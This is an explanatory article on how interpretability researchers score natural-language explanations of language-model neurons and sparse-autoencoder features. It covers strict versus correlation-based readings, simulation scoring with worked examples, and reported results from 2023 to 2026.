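# How to Judge Imperfect Natural-Language Explanations of Neurons

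## What a neuron explanation claims

A neuron explanation is a short text, often just a phrase such as "days of the week", that describes which inputs make one unit of a neural network respond. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, write these explanations because nobody designs the units by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its job, and people have to find out afterwards what each part does. Since 2023, language models have written most of the explanations, sometimes hundreds of thousands in one project. Almost every explanation is wrong about some inputs, either because the unit doesn't respond to something the phrase describes or because it responds to something the phrase leaves out. Anyone who wants to rely on an explanation therefore has to establish what it predicts and then judge how wrong it is.

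### Neurons, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-2 receives "revamp" as "rev" and "amp". Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the model's layers update one after another. Each layer includes a feed-forward block, which multiplies the list by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the numbers between the two multiplications. Its value on a token, called its activation, is act(h · w), where h is the list that enters the block, w is the neuron's column in the first matrix, and act is the nonlinear function. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. Some researchers use "neuron" more broadly, for any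 single number in a layer's output.

Many of the units people now explain are features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations. An encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where x is the layer's activations and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder rebuilds the layer as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training balances accurate rebuilding against sparsity, and typically fewer than 1% of the entries of f are above zero for a given input. Each entry is a feature, and its column in W_dec is its direction. An SAE usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Like a neuron, a feature outputs one number per token. People explain and score both in the same way, and most of what follows about neurons also applies to features.

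### How researchers get an explanation

Researchers usually run a large body of text through the network, record the unit's activation on every token, and look for what the passages with the highest activations have in common. Kim and colleagues give two easy cases. One feature fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", so it seems to track mathematics. Another fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which are linked by their misspelling rather than their meaning.

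A person can write explanations for a few dozen neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 instead. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the five excerpts on which each neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4, the explainer, received the tokens of those excerpts with a rescaled activation beside each one, and completed a sentence that began "the main thing this neuron does is find".

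Five extreme passages are little evidence about a unit that may fire thousands of times, and later pipelines give the explainer examples from more of the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations, with up to 32 tokens of preceding text. In other recent methods, a model proposes an explanation, then repeatedly tests and revises it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses no examples and translates a feature's direction directly into words. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats a suggestion from earlier work that automated interpretations are only hypotheses about what a feature corresponds to, which seems the right way to treat the explanations from all of these methods.

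### Why the guess is usually imperfect

In 2023, OpenAI released the explanations GPT-4 wrote for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 had a simulation score of at least 0.8. This score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those a model predicts from the explanation. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and today's models are far stronger. But the low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves, which limits how much a better explainer can raise the scores.

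A neuron activates to varying degrees, which a phrase naming a category doesn't capture. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how single neurons in a Llama model respond to news stories. One neuron, which the paper associates mainly with science and technology, activated only moderately for stories about microprocessors, though these are central to that topic. Its activations were near the top of their range for stories that mix technology with business, such as one on Wi-Fi subscription plans, and near the bottom for a story about gene tweaking and marathon running. An explainer given only the strongest examples might well have written "telecoms business". These illustrations are hand-picked, so they don't establish how common the pattern is, but they show how a summary of the strongest examples can miss the ordinary ones.

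Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. Feldhus and Kopf trace this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. A short phrase can describe only one of these kinds of input, unless it becomes a list. Some behaviour may have no short description at all. OpenAI raises the possibility that some neurons represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for.

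Kim and colleagues stress that SAE features come with no ground-truth explanation, and that different explainers often produce contradictory explanations for the same feature. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) doubt that many real neurons have a single correct explanation, so they advise against grading an explanation by its resemblance to a reference text. The remaining option is to check the explanation against the neuron's own behaviour.

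### Two ways to turn a phrase into a prediction

"Days of the week" is a noun phrase, so it is neither true nor false. To check it against a neuron, somebody has to add a rule for how the neuron should behave if the explanation is right.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, supply a strict rule: the neuron fires on all and only the inputs that the phrase picks out. They treat the meaning of an explanation E as a set of strings, written ⟦E⟧. Given a set Q of test inputs, the explanation of neuron a claims that

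a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧, for every q in Q.

In the paper's example, the explanation is "years between 2000 and 2003". The set ⟦E⟧ contains "2000", "2001", "the year before 2002" and infinitely many other ways to refer to the same years, so in practice a tester works with a finite sample of it. Q might contain the four years written as digits, plus "pizza" and "$5.75" to check whether the neuron fires when it should not.

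The rule can fail in two ways. A false alarm is an input that the explanation covers but on which the neuron does not fire, such as "2001" in this example. A miss is an input on which the neuron fires although the explanation does not cover it, such as "pizza". Huang and colleagues, who call these Type I and Type II errors, found many of both among the GPT-2 XL explanations. The neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. It also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and its false alarms involved days without "on" in front, so the explanation evidently left out the preposition.

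Oikarinen and colleagues define an explanation more loosely, as a human-readable approximation of the function that maps each input to the neuron's activation on it. An approximation can be better or worse without being strictly true or false. To measure how good it is, they put the neuron's activations on a set of inputs into one vector, a, and the degree to which the explanation applies to each input into another, c. The values in c can come from human raters, labelled data, or a language model's predictions. The explanation's score is a function of a and c, and they show that 19 published evaluation methods fit this scheme but differ in the function they use.

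The strict rule is a special case, in which both vectors contain only zeros and ones and the explanation holds when they are identical. Hardly any explanation passes. Huang and colleagues know this, and in practice they count errors and report rates, so the two camps are closer than their definitions suggest, but they still disagree about how much a given observation should count. Suppose a neuron outputs 9 on "Wednesday", 8 on "Friday", 0.1 on "pizza" and 0 on "table". The strict rule treats "pizza" as an error as serious as any other, but "pizza" barely lowers the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

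### What both readings leave open

The pizza example depends on the threshold above which a neuron counts as firing. Huang and colleagues set it at zero, which suits a function like ReLU that outputs exactly zero most of the time. GPT-2's nonlinear function is smoother and lets slightly negative numbers through, so there a threshold of zero separates positive from negative and can count a very faint response as firing. For neurons in the broader sense, like those Haider and colleagues studied, the activations for any one topic roughly follow a bell curve, with no gap between on and off. When Oikarinen and colleagues need a yes-or-no answer, they instead count the top share of activations, such as the highest 5%, as firing. This makes all neurons fire equally often by definition, and they concede that no one threshold works well for every neuron.

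The next choice is the unit of text. A neuron has one activation per token, but an explanation usually concerns words, phrases or whole passages. When a string spans several tokens, Huang and colleagues take the highest activation among them, so "Raspberry Pi" counts as a hit if any of its tokens activates the neuron. Longer strings have more tokens that could do so. A tester who scores whole passages will therefore record fewer false alarms than one who scores tokens, and may record more misses, even though the neuron and the explanation are the same. The surrounding words also matter. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for days of the week that fires on full sentences but only slightly on the single word "Monday".

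The accuracy of an explanation also depends on the population of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, taking one activation per sentence for each neuron in its last layer. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences opened with a date and reported an event, while the top sentences from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each set looks coherent and would have led to a confident explanation. Across 25 neurons and four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. A claim that a neuron responds to "all and only" inputs of some kind is therefore incomplete until it specifies the population of inputs, since an explanation can be fairly accurate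 for Quora and useless for fiction.

Last, the prediction can be yes-or-no or graded. A graded test uses information that is lost when activations are split into two classes. But "days of the week" contains nothing about whether Monday should produce a higher activation than Friday, so whoever turns the phrase into graded predictions has to add that. In the scheme of Oikarinen and colleagues, the degree to which an explanation applies may be the fraction of raters who see the concept in an input. Comparing that fraction with activations assumes that clearer examples activate the neuron more strongly. In the published examples for the technology neuron in Llama, however, the clearest cases had mid-range activations.

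The right answer to each of these choices depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the general principle that people only ever interpret a network at some level of precision, and by some metric that defines precision. A coarse explanation is enough for somebody who wants to nudge a model's behaviour, but somebody who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much finer one. Testers should fix the choices before looking at the results, because with this much freedom they can nearly always find a reading on which a mediocre explanation does well.

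### Is ordinary language too vague?

Even when a tester has settled all of that, Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary language is a poor medium for explaining neurons. Words are vague, ambiguous and dependent on context. This is a strength in conversation, since a listener who is unsure can ask, but nobody can ask GPT-4 to clarify one of the 307,200 labels it wrote.

Their examples are real explanations from the 2023 collection. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It names a general concept, E, and then a narrower one inside it, E′, so a reader cannot tell whether the neuron should fire on the rest of E, such as question marks. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" and "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai" have the same form. This ambiguity affects scoring. If the neuron doesn't fire on question marks, the broad reading (E)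 gives a false alarm and the narrow reading (E′) is correct. If it does fire on them, the broad reading is correct and the narrow reading has a miss.

A second family contains the words "related to". Huang and colleagues found these words in more than 30% of the explanations, and write that "the explanations often need their own explanations". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might include all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" might refer to words that start with those two letters, or to the English negative prefixes, including "un", "in" and "non". Even "between 2000 and 2003" leaves unclear whether the end years count.

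Their own experiment gives mixed evidence on how much this matters in practice. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fall under each explanation, wrote a sentence around each one, and judged whether other strings that made the neuron fire also belonged under the explanation. A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid, which suggests that the meaning is usually clear enough to test. But a model that lists 20 examples will tend to choose typical ones rather than borderline ones, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous sentences they found, so the reported error rates apply to clear cases. Explanations about form, such as spelling, had a precision (the share of matching inputs on which the neuron fires) of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest. Clearer wording could explain the difference, though neurons that track spelling may just be simpler.

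Labels are still loosely worded. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives a random sample of labels for features of Gemma 2, a Google model, including "technical terms and descriptions related to video compression standards" and "statements and references in legal or formal contexts".

Huang and colleagues considered a restricted form of English as a remedy, but reasoned that readers would need training to interpret it, so it may be better to adopt a formalism that already has exact rules, such as a programming language. Boggust and colleagues took up the idea with semantic regexes, patterns that combine a few kinds of component: an exact string, a word in all its grammatical forms, a category of meaning, and a context in which the pattern applies. Across three sets of SAE features, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary phrases and more consistent.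 Given different samples of the same feature's examples, the explainer produced the identical pattern 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for two methods of generating English phrases.

They also ran a study with 24 AI experts, who read a description and then wrote three phrases that should make the feature fire and one near miss that should not. On 9 of 12 features, participants did at least as well with the patterns as with English descriptions. One English description failed in a way similar to the examples Huang and colleagues list. It was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format", and one participant took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", without which the feature does not fire. With the pattern (a time, then the exact string "p.m."), every participant included "p.m." Participants needed only a short description and one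 example to use the notation, so people seem to need less training than Huang and colleagues feared.

Unlike a program, the notation can give different results on the same string depending on who applies it, because a person or a model has to decide what belongs to a category of meaning. Boggust and colleagues report a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but the pattern "musician" wrongly suggests that it would also fire strongly on the word "guitarist". Their notation also leaves open whether "fruit" matches "Fruit". It is an improvement because it removes the "specifically" and "related to" problems, but its category words are still vague.

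### Does a fixed simulator settle the meaning?

A practical reply to the whole argument is to choose one language model as the simulator, give it the explanation and a text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token. Other readers might interpret "specifically periods" differently, but this simulator either predicts firing on the question mark or does not. If the simulator and its instructions stay the same for every explanation, each phrase has one definite reading.

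*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this. The study kept one scoring model, Gemini Flash, and varied the other steps for SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It measured stability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, so a value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the conditions change. Simulation scores were stable when the explanations were reworded, at 0.86 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus, so the simulator does seem to respond more to a phrase's meaning than to its wording. But when the same model judged whether marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation, stability under rewording fell to 0.24 and 0.27.

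Fixing the simulator does not address the population of inputs. In the same experiments, the stability of simulation scores was slightly below zero for both models when a feature's activating examples were randomly redrawn, and 0.03 and 0.16 when they came from a different body of text. Some of the instability between bodies of text is legitimate, since a feature may specialise in one kind of text, but van der Ben and colleagues found poor stability even between two collections of general web text.

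The phrase also doesn't specify which simulator to use. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) compared four language models as simulators and found that no type of explanation had a stable advantage across models and datasets. The explanations included word-importance scores and written rationales as well as SAE concepts, so the result applies to neuron explanations only by analogy, though the analogy is close. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description.

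A more basic difficulty is that people also read these explanations and may interpret them differently from the simulator. If the simulator predicts activation for "the 'p.m.' format" only where the letters appear, but an engineer takes the phrase to mean the evening, a high score supports a different claim from the one the engineer understood. A fixed simulator usefully makes scores repeatable if the test texts are also fixed, but it doesn't ensure that readers interpret the phrase the same way. Part of the remedy is to publish the interpretation along with the phrase. For "days of the week", the interpretation might be that the activation is above zero on the token that names the day, in English web text from a stated source, whether or not "on" comes before it, and on no other token there. This claim about the GPT-2 XL neuron fails on the first "Thursday" without an "on", and a reader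 can see which part of it to change.

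## Scoring an explanation by simulating the neuron

An explanation of a neuron is informative if it lets a reader predict what the neuron will do. In 2023, Bills and colleagues turned this idea into the simulation score, which is still widely used. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several cooperating language models to explain polysemantic neurons, defines its main measure the same way.

### Explain, simulate, compare

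In the first step, GPT-4 writes its phrase from the neuron's five top excerpts and their rescaled activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the researchers set negative activations to zero, scaled the rest linearly to a range of 0 to 10, and rounded to whole numbers. A 10 beside a token therefore marks the neuron's peak, whether the raw activation was 3 or 30.

In the second step, GPT-4 acts as the simulator. Its new prompt contains the phrase, a few worked examples about other neurons, an excerpt without activations, and a warning that most activations will be 0. The simulator has no access to GPT-2 XL or to the excerpts used to write the phrase, so the phrase is its only source of information about this neuron.

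In the third step, the researchers compared the simulated activations with the true ones on every token of the test excerpts. They usually mixed strongly activating excerpts with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that neurons fire so rarely that random text alone seldom contains a representative sample of their activity.

### How token probabilities become an activation

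The simulator doesn't write down a number for each token. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the prediction is an average over those probabilities. The researchers keep the probabilities of the eleven answers "0" to "10", rescale them so that they add up to 1, and compute the expected activation

s = 0 · P(0) + 1 · P(1) + … + 10 · P(10).

Suppose the explanation is "days of the week". For "Wednesday", the simulator might give a probability of 0.5 to "10", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to "0", so the expected activation is 5 + 2.4 + 0 = 7.4. For "midweek", it might give 0.9 to "0" and 0.1 to "5", so the expected activation is 0.5. If the researchers used only the most likely answer, the prediction for "midweek" would be 0, which ignores the 0.1 probability of "5".

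Running GPT-4 once per token would be slow, so Bills and colleagues put the word "unknown" after each token of the excerpt, where the activation would go, and read off GPT-4's probabilities at all of those positions in a single run. At each position, GPT-4 had access to the excerpt only up to that token. This restriction is fair because GPT-2 XL also computes a token's activations without the later text.

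The simulator must be a model whose token probabilities are available. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that this rules out most proprietary models.

### The correlation

Write a₁, a₂, … for the true activations on the test tokens and s₁, s₂, … for the simulated ones, with averages ā and s̄. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ],

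where each sum runs over every token of every test excerpt, pooled together. The score is 1 when the true activations are an exact straight-line function of the simulated ones with a positive slope. It is around 0 when the predictions are no use, and it can be negative. If the simulator predicts the same value everywhere, the denominator is zero and there is no score.

Multiplying every prediction sᵢ by a positive number c and adding a constant d doesn't change r. The average becomes c·s̄ + d, so d cancels out of every deviation from the average, and each deviation is c times what it was. The factor c then appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels too. This is useful because the simulator isn't told whether the neuron's activations peak at 3 or at 30. Bills and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert simulated activations into the neuron's own units, but,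 as Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, this doesn't change the score if the line slopes upwards. Stretching the predictions unevenly can change r. For example, squaring perfect predictions keeps their order the same but generally lowers r below 1.

An example with six tokens shows which errors lower the correlation most. Suppose the true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2, so the neuron fires strongly on the third token and weakly on the sixth. Their average is 1.67. A simulator that predicts 10 on the third token and 0 elsewhere has the same average. The numerator is 63.3 and the denominator is √(51.3 × 83.3) = 65.4, so r = 0.97. The table compares this with other predictions.

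| Simulated activations | Description | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | misses the weak firing | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 2, 0 | also has a faint false alarm | 0.94 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10 | finds both firings, at equal strength | 0.81 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | misses the weak firing and has a full false alarm | 0.56 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | misses the strong firing | 0.05 |

Missing the weak firing lowers the correlation by only 0.03, while a confident false alarm on the fifth token lowers it by another 0.41. If the simulator's prediction for that token is uncertain, with an expected activation of only 2, the drop is small, so hedged predictions reduce the penalty for a vague phrase. The third row shows why a simulation score can't be read as a count of exceptions. It has no false alarms or misses, so it would beat every other row under the strict "all and only" rule. But its correlation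 is lower than that of a prediction that misses one of the two firings, because it predicts the same activation for the weak firing as for the strong one.

### What a score of 0.8 means

OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 as a sign that GPT-4 could use the explanation to predict most of the neuron's "top-activating" behaviour. The qualification "top-activating" matters because a few large activations can supply most of the variation that the predictions have to match. In the six-token example, the single activation of 8 supplies 78% of it, and real neurons' activations can be just as uneven because the neurons are silent on most tokens.

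The square of the correlation score is the share of variance in the true activations that a straight-line function of the simulated ones accounts for. A score of r = 0.8 therefore means 64% of the variance on the test tokens, not that 80% of the predictions are right. For example, suppose a neuron fires on 10 tokens out of 1,000, and a simulator correctly predicts five of those firings but also predicts five that don't happen. The simulator is right on 99% of tokens, but its correlation is only about 0.5.

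As in that example, r is close to √(precision × recall) when activations and predictions are both either on or off and firing is rare. Recall here is the share of the neuron's firings that the explanation covers. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 tokens in a long text. An explanation that covers all of them and 56 others has a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.8. An explanation that covers only 64 of the 100 and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.64. It also scores about 0.8, although the first explanation is too broad and the second too narrow.

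In practice, broad explanations can score too high. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is just the word "stop", the simulator can predict that the feature fires on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. The false alarm in the six-token example lowered the score a lot, but such false alarms can occur only if the test excerpts contain the word in the wrong context. Excerpts chosen because the feature fires strongly on them contain few such cases.

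An explanation can also score highly without identifying what the neuron does for the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might prepare the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the same explanation would score equally well in either case. Bills and colleagues devised a separate test, ablation scoring, to measure effects on the output, but it takes more compute, so they mostly used the correlation score as a substitute. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

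### The results of 2023

Only about one in 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons reached a score of 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those "not very interesting". The average score, which Choi and colleagues quote, was 0.151. Other researchers soon used a lower threshold. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* treats neurons that score above 0.35 as reasonably interpretable.

Human explanations scored better than GPT-4's, but still not well. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalyses the released activations, notes low scores for both and describes GPT-4's explanations as too broad, using a general term where a narrower one would have fitted the data.

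Bills and colleagues also checked whether the score agreed with human judgement. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, so it might have written phrases that helped it predict activations in a way no human reader could follow. The researchers therefore asked people which explanations they preferred, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people favoured the higher-scoring ones. This suggests that higher scores generally indicate better explanations, but it doesn't settle what a particular score means.

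Scores rose slowly as the explainer model became more capable. Larger simulators also predicted better but did not reach human performance. Scores dropped sharply for neurons in larger networks, which is a problem because the method is intended for the largest models. Neurons in later layers also scored worse than those in early layers. Some changes helped, including using a different activation function in the network under study and revising explanations in light of counterexamples.

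### Simulators trained for the job

Choi and colleagues, at the interpretability lab Transluce, applied the method to all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model more than five times the size of GPT-2 XL. These neurons can have both large positive and large negative activations, so the researchers generated one explanation for each neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones.

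A prompted simulator was too slow for this because the task required a large model and a long prompt. The researchers instead fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a simulator. Given an explanation and an excerpt, it learned to predict the neuron's activation on each token, scaled and rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10.

Ideally, they would have trained the simulator on accurate explanations, but those were what they were trying to find, so they worked in two stages. They trained a first simulator on explanations drawn at random from a pool of candidates, many of them poor. They then used it to pick the best candidate for each neuron in a new sample, and trained the final simulator on those picks.

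The fast simulator made it practical to generate many explanations and keep those that scored best. For each neuron and each sign of its activation, the explainer wrote 25 candidates, and the simulator scored them on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

One of the researchers wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen neurons, using the same examples as the explainer. With the fine-tuned simulator, the automated explanations averaged 0.61 on fresh excerpts and the human ones averaged 0.55. This comparison might have been unfair because the simulator had been trained on explanations written by a similar explainer, so the team scored both sets again using the 2023 prompting method and a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters and no special training. The automated explanations still scored higher,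 averaging 0.38 compared with 0.34 for the human ones.

People no longer ranked above models, as they had in 2023, at least under these conditions. The human expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and tried three explanations on average, with the simulator's score as feedback, while the automated system chose the best of 25. Much of the system's advantage could come from having more attempts.

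Fine-tuning also brings back the worry about a private code, because a trained simulator can learn links between the wording of explanations and activations that mean nothing to a human reader. It would then reward explanations that people find less clear. To address this, Choi and colleagues suggest training the simulator on activations that people predict from the explanation. A simulator's biases could also pass to other models that learn from the explanations it scores highest. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) follows the Transluce recipe for its simulator, searches for the explanation whose simulated activations correlate best with each feature's real ones, and trains an explainer to produce such explanations directly from the feature's vector.

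### Simulating vision neurons

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), by Oikarinen and Weng, introduced simulation scoring for neurons in vision networks. It uses SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, and takes SigLIP's output for the explanation and an image as the simulated activation. *LINE* (2026), which uses language models to write and revise explanations of vision neurons, follows the same protocol of running SigLIP on a standard set of test images, such as ImageNet, and correlating its outputs with the neuron's activations on those images. The outputs don't need to be converted to a 0 to 10 scale, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

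Oikarinen and Weng found that explanations from three earlier methods did poorly on this test. One reason could be that a vision neuron may have several roles, some of which don't show up in the images that activate it most.

Other researchers predict activations for parts of an image. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses one simulator for image patches and GPT-4o for words. In one example, a neuron responds to the patches that show a desk lamp, and the simulator, given the explanation, picks out the same area. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead turns each patch into a caption and uses a small Google model, Gemma4-12b, to write the explanations and simulate the activations. The captions are an extra source of error. One describes a patch of sky as "serene and peaceful", and that mood might appear in an explanation even though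 the vision network may not represent it.

People can also act as the simulator. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) observes that earlier crowdsourced studies mostly asked whether an explanation matched a neuron's highest-activating inputs, which measures only recall. Its own crowdsourced study scores explanations by the correlation between people's judgements and the neuron's activations.

### Scores with newer models

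Average scores have risen since 2023, but both the models and the test materials have changed. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as explainer and simulator for features of an SAE for Pythia-160M. Average scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, depending on which of four text collections supplied the test sequences. Pythia-160M is a very small language model, and each sequence had only 32 tokens.

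For a more direct comparison with the 2023 results, Chen used 400 of the original GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4's explanations and the original test excerpts, and replaced only the simulator. The new simulator was Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and does not generate text. The average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197, and Jev did better on 256 of the 400 neurons. Most of the gain came from predicting which excerpts had higher activations overall, and little came from finding the right tokens within an excerpt. When Chen compared only the rank order of the activations, Jev no longer did better.

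Chen also tested Jev on 49 SAE features from GPT-2 small, using newly cut 64-token passages. Jev averaged 0.331, and an untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.194. Jev averaged 0.478 on the 17-token snippets that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores for the same features. In a controlled comparison, the shorter length alone raised the score by 0.084.

| Units explained | Simulator | Average score | Source |
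|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | GPT-4 | 0.151 | Bills and colleagues |
| 100 Llama-3.1-8B neurons | Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 0.38 | Choi and colleagues |
| The same 100 neurons | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.61 | Choi and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M SAE features | Gemini Flash | 0.567 to 0.705 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Jev | 0.197 | Chen |
| 49 GPT-2 small SAE features | Jev | 0.331 | Chen |
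| The same 49 features | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.194 | Chen |

Only the rows that share a set of units isolate the simulator, so the table as a whole does not rank simulators. The networks, kinds of unit, explanations and test texts all differ between studies, and Chen shows that a simulator can get part of its score without reading the explanation. None of these simulators is among the strongest models of late 2026, and Chen ran no current closed language model. It is still unknown how well a frontier model would score on the 1,000 best or the 300,000 worst neurons of 2023.

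### Three causes of a low score

A neuron may score 0.1 because its explanation is bad, because the simulator failed to apply a good explanation, or because no short description fits the neuron. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, but changing one part of the set-up at a time often can.

One can test the explanation by scoring other phrases with the same neuron and simulator. Choi and colleagues show five candidates that their explainer wrote for one neuron in the last layer of the Llama model. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. A phrase about capital letters, especially "A" and "B", scored 0.28. A list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The neuron was easy to describe and the simulator could use the description, so the low scores were due to the phrases.

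Generating more candidate explanations brings diminishing returns. Across 2,000 neurons, the average score of the best candidate rose quickly at first and then flattened towards a limit. The curve was regular enough that results for up to 25 candidates predicted those for 50. If dozens of varied attempts have failed to explain a neuron well, further sampling from the same explainer will probably not help. A better explainer might, since the trained explainers in the same study had higher limits.

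One way to test a simulator is to give the same explanations to a different simulator and compare the scores. In the Transluce comparison, identical explanations of identical neurons averaged 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so a large part of the shortfall at 0.38 came from the simulator. But the higher score may overstate the quality of the explanations if the fine-tuned simulator had learned to guess what the explainer usually means by its stock phrases. A cleaner test uses artificial neurons whose correct description is known in advance, such as the "neuron puzzles" written by Bills and colleagues. A simulator that scores badly on a puzzle even with the correct description in its prompt is too weak to simulate that kind of pattern.

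When neither new phrases nor better simulators raise a neuron's score, the neuron itself is the most likely cause. The best evidence that this happened in 2023 comes from an experiment by Bills and colleagues. They started with a random direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons. GPT-4 explained the direction and simulated it, and the researchers then adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations correlated better with the simulation. After several rounds in layer 10, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's ordinary neurons. GPT-4 could evidently explain and simulate some directions in that layer, so its weakness can't be the whole reason for the neurons' low scores.

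The experiment doesn't prove that the neurons had no short description. The procedure selected directions because they were easy for GPT-4, so a neuron with a simple pattern that GPT-4 overlooked would still have scored poorly. The Transluce data offer weaker evidence that some neurons are harder to describe than others, since the human and automated scores were correlated across neurons under both simulators. But that correlation could also arise if some descriptions are harder for any Llama simulator to apply.

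The permitted length of an explanation also matters, since a polysemantic neuron may score well only if the explainer is allowed to write a list. Anyone who claims that a neuron "has no explanation" should therefore report the permitted length, the number of candidate explanations and the simulator used.

### Rebuilding activations from text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, extended the idea of judging a text by what a model can recover from it. They trained two models together. A verbalizer turns all the activations of one layer at one token into a short text, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activations from the text alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect rebuilding, and they reached 0.6 to 0.8.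 They acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, they start both models on ordinary summaries and penalise drift from that style, but the texts still contain inventions, such as naming a king when the passage refers only to his dynasty. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation without explaining what it does. In their example, a text describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second part can be false without lowering the score. Some evidence suggests that identification alone can account for much of the score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens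 of the original passage, and no description, reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder whose texts often quoted the passage at length. Truth does affect the score, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the rebuilding more than deleting false ones did. But those claims were about the input text, and Šekrst and Geld point out that nobody tested claims about the model's reasoning in this way. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, propose a training signal that requires a text to predict the whole range of activations compatible with it instead of a single one. In tests on three families of open models, it slowed the growth of invented details during training.

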